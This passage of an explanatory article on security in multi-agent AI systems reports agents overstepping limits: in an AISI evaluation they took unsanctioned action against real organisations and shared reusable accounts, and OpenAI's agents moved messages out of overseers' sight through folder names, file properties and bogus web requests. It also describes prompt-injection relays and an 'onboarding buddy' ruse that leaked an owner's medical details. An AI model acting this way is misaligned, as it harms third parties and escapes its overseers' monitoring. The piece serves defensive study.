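Impossible tasks probably can't explain every such case. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge on seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, in some cases even though they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts it had left behind, and later agents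 found and used them.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual traffic. The institute cautions that it saw only a few such events and isn't yet certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### Protective agents that nobody designed

On an internal Microsoft platform, a few agents began to resist attacks without specific instructions to do so. The platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several models, became active every few minutes, and used a public forum, private messages and a marketplace. They had been interacting for weeks when Microsoft Research tested them.

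These protective agents did not stop the relay message that leaked data from all six agents in a test group. The message reached agents that had never dealt with the attacker. It returned to the first agent after six hops and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, stopping only when the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the agents' owners.

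Another attack would have been harder for a firewall agent to spot. The tester told one agent to act as a second agent's "onboarding buddy", ask about its setup and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the second disclosed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The messages between the two agents contained no trace of the tester, so a guard that checked only those messages would have seen a colleague offering help.

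One agent, which had been instructed only to protect its owner's private data, began posting frequent public warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted the same norms before encountering an attack. The two agents were in effect firewall agents, because their warnings helped others refuse.

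Microsoft Research reports that this behaviour limited how far attacks spread, but it does not say how many agents were involved or how much the spread fell. There was no comparable platform without the warnings, and some agents may have refused because they had themselves learned from earlier attacks. Still, the repeated wording is fairly good evidence that at least some of the resistance came from the manifesto.

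It is unclear why protective agents emerged here and not on OpenAI's message board. One possible reason is that each Microsoft agent had an owner's data to protect, so a warning about privacy supported its existing instructions. Most agents on OpenAI's board wanted to cheat, and heeding a warning would have meant giving that up. The Microsoft agents also had weeks to develop norms, whereas most of the Hugging Face attack took place within about a day.

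The platform's voting system could work against a firewall agent. When agents joined in a false accusation against a peer, one agent objected, calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", and received more downvotes than upvotes. Agents with low scores lost access to some tools, so an agent that kept objecting to a popular falsehood could have lost the tools it needed to counter it. An operator could exempt firewall agents from such penalties, but would then have to prevent attackers from posing as firewall agents.

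### What searches of Moltbook found

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is a much larger and less controlled setting. Searches of the site have found roughly 2,000 attempts to insert self-spreading content, but no sign that any of it spread over several hops. This agrees with what Papadopoulos and colleagues found on a local copy of the site.

The true success rate would probably be below 0.15 per cent if the 2,000 attempts were independent and any success would have been visible, but neither condition is likely to hold. Many attempts may have been near-copies, and a search of public posts could miss content that agents had reworded, sent privately or stored in memory files. Even a very low success rate could matter, because every agent on the site might be able to read a payload that worked.

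Researchers have also questioned how much of the activity on Moltbook was autonomous. A person can tell an agent what to post or write through its account. If people produced many of the posts, the site is weaker evidence of how agents influence one another. A few people might have been behind an idea that seemed to spread across the site, and spreading payloads might have been absent partly because few agents were acting on what they read.

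### Channels that nobody knows about

Some messages between agents are harder to find than those on Moltbook. The audit of evaluation software by Wu and colleagues found a hidden channel between supposedly separate test runs, but left open whether agents would use one. OpenAI's agents repeatedly used hidden channels. They wrote messages into folder names, the properties of stored files and requests for nonexistent web pages, and they shared some files through outside services.

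A firewall agent that reads only the known channels can't inspect messages sent any other way. At OpenAI, these agents had no approved channel between them, so an operator would have had no obvious place to put a firewall agent. Suppose an infected agent infects, on average, 1.8 others through ordinary messages and 1.2 through an unknown channel, giving an R of 3. A perfect filter on the ordinary messages still leaves R at 1.2, so the infection can keep spreading, and an operator who sees the filter's clean logs may conclude that it has stopped.

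The operator can monitor each agent's actions and reasoning instead of its messages. An agent that starts reading a stranger's notes in a software store is behaving oddly, no matter which channel the notes came through. The operator can also probe for hidden channels before a test, as Wu and colleagues did. This finds only the channels the operator thinks to check, so it works best when the agents have no network access beyond what their task requires.

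### When agents belong to different owners

All these measures rely on an operator with authority over the agents. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents' owners share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

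An organisation that controls every agent can put a firewall agent on any link it knows about, read all the logs and restart any agent. No member of a shared environment can do this alone. The platform's operator could run a guard and make it a condition of joining, but the members would have to agree on what it may read, when it may isolate an agent and who is liable for its mistakes. Microsoft Research recommends several measures that suit such an operator, including limits on how many times a message can be forwarded, quarantine for suspected outbreaks and records of what each agent sent and to whom.

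In an open environment, an owner can protect its own agents and warn others, but it can't make them act on the warning. Suppose R is 1.8 and a company runs 10 per cent of the agents. Making all of its agents perfectly resistant would lower R only to 1.62. To stop the spread, 44 per cent of all agents would have to be perfectly resistant. Reid and colleagues conclude that controlling such risks increasingly depends on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action, and that no existing organisation is in a position to deal with some of them.

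The Hugging Face incident began under singular governance and ended in an open environment. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it did not know what they were doing outside its network. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but had no control over the agents. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked them out of its systems and asked the company hosting a hijacked machine to do the same, and on 16 July it disclosed the attack. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July, when the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found.
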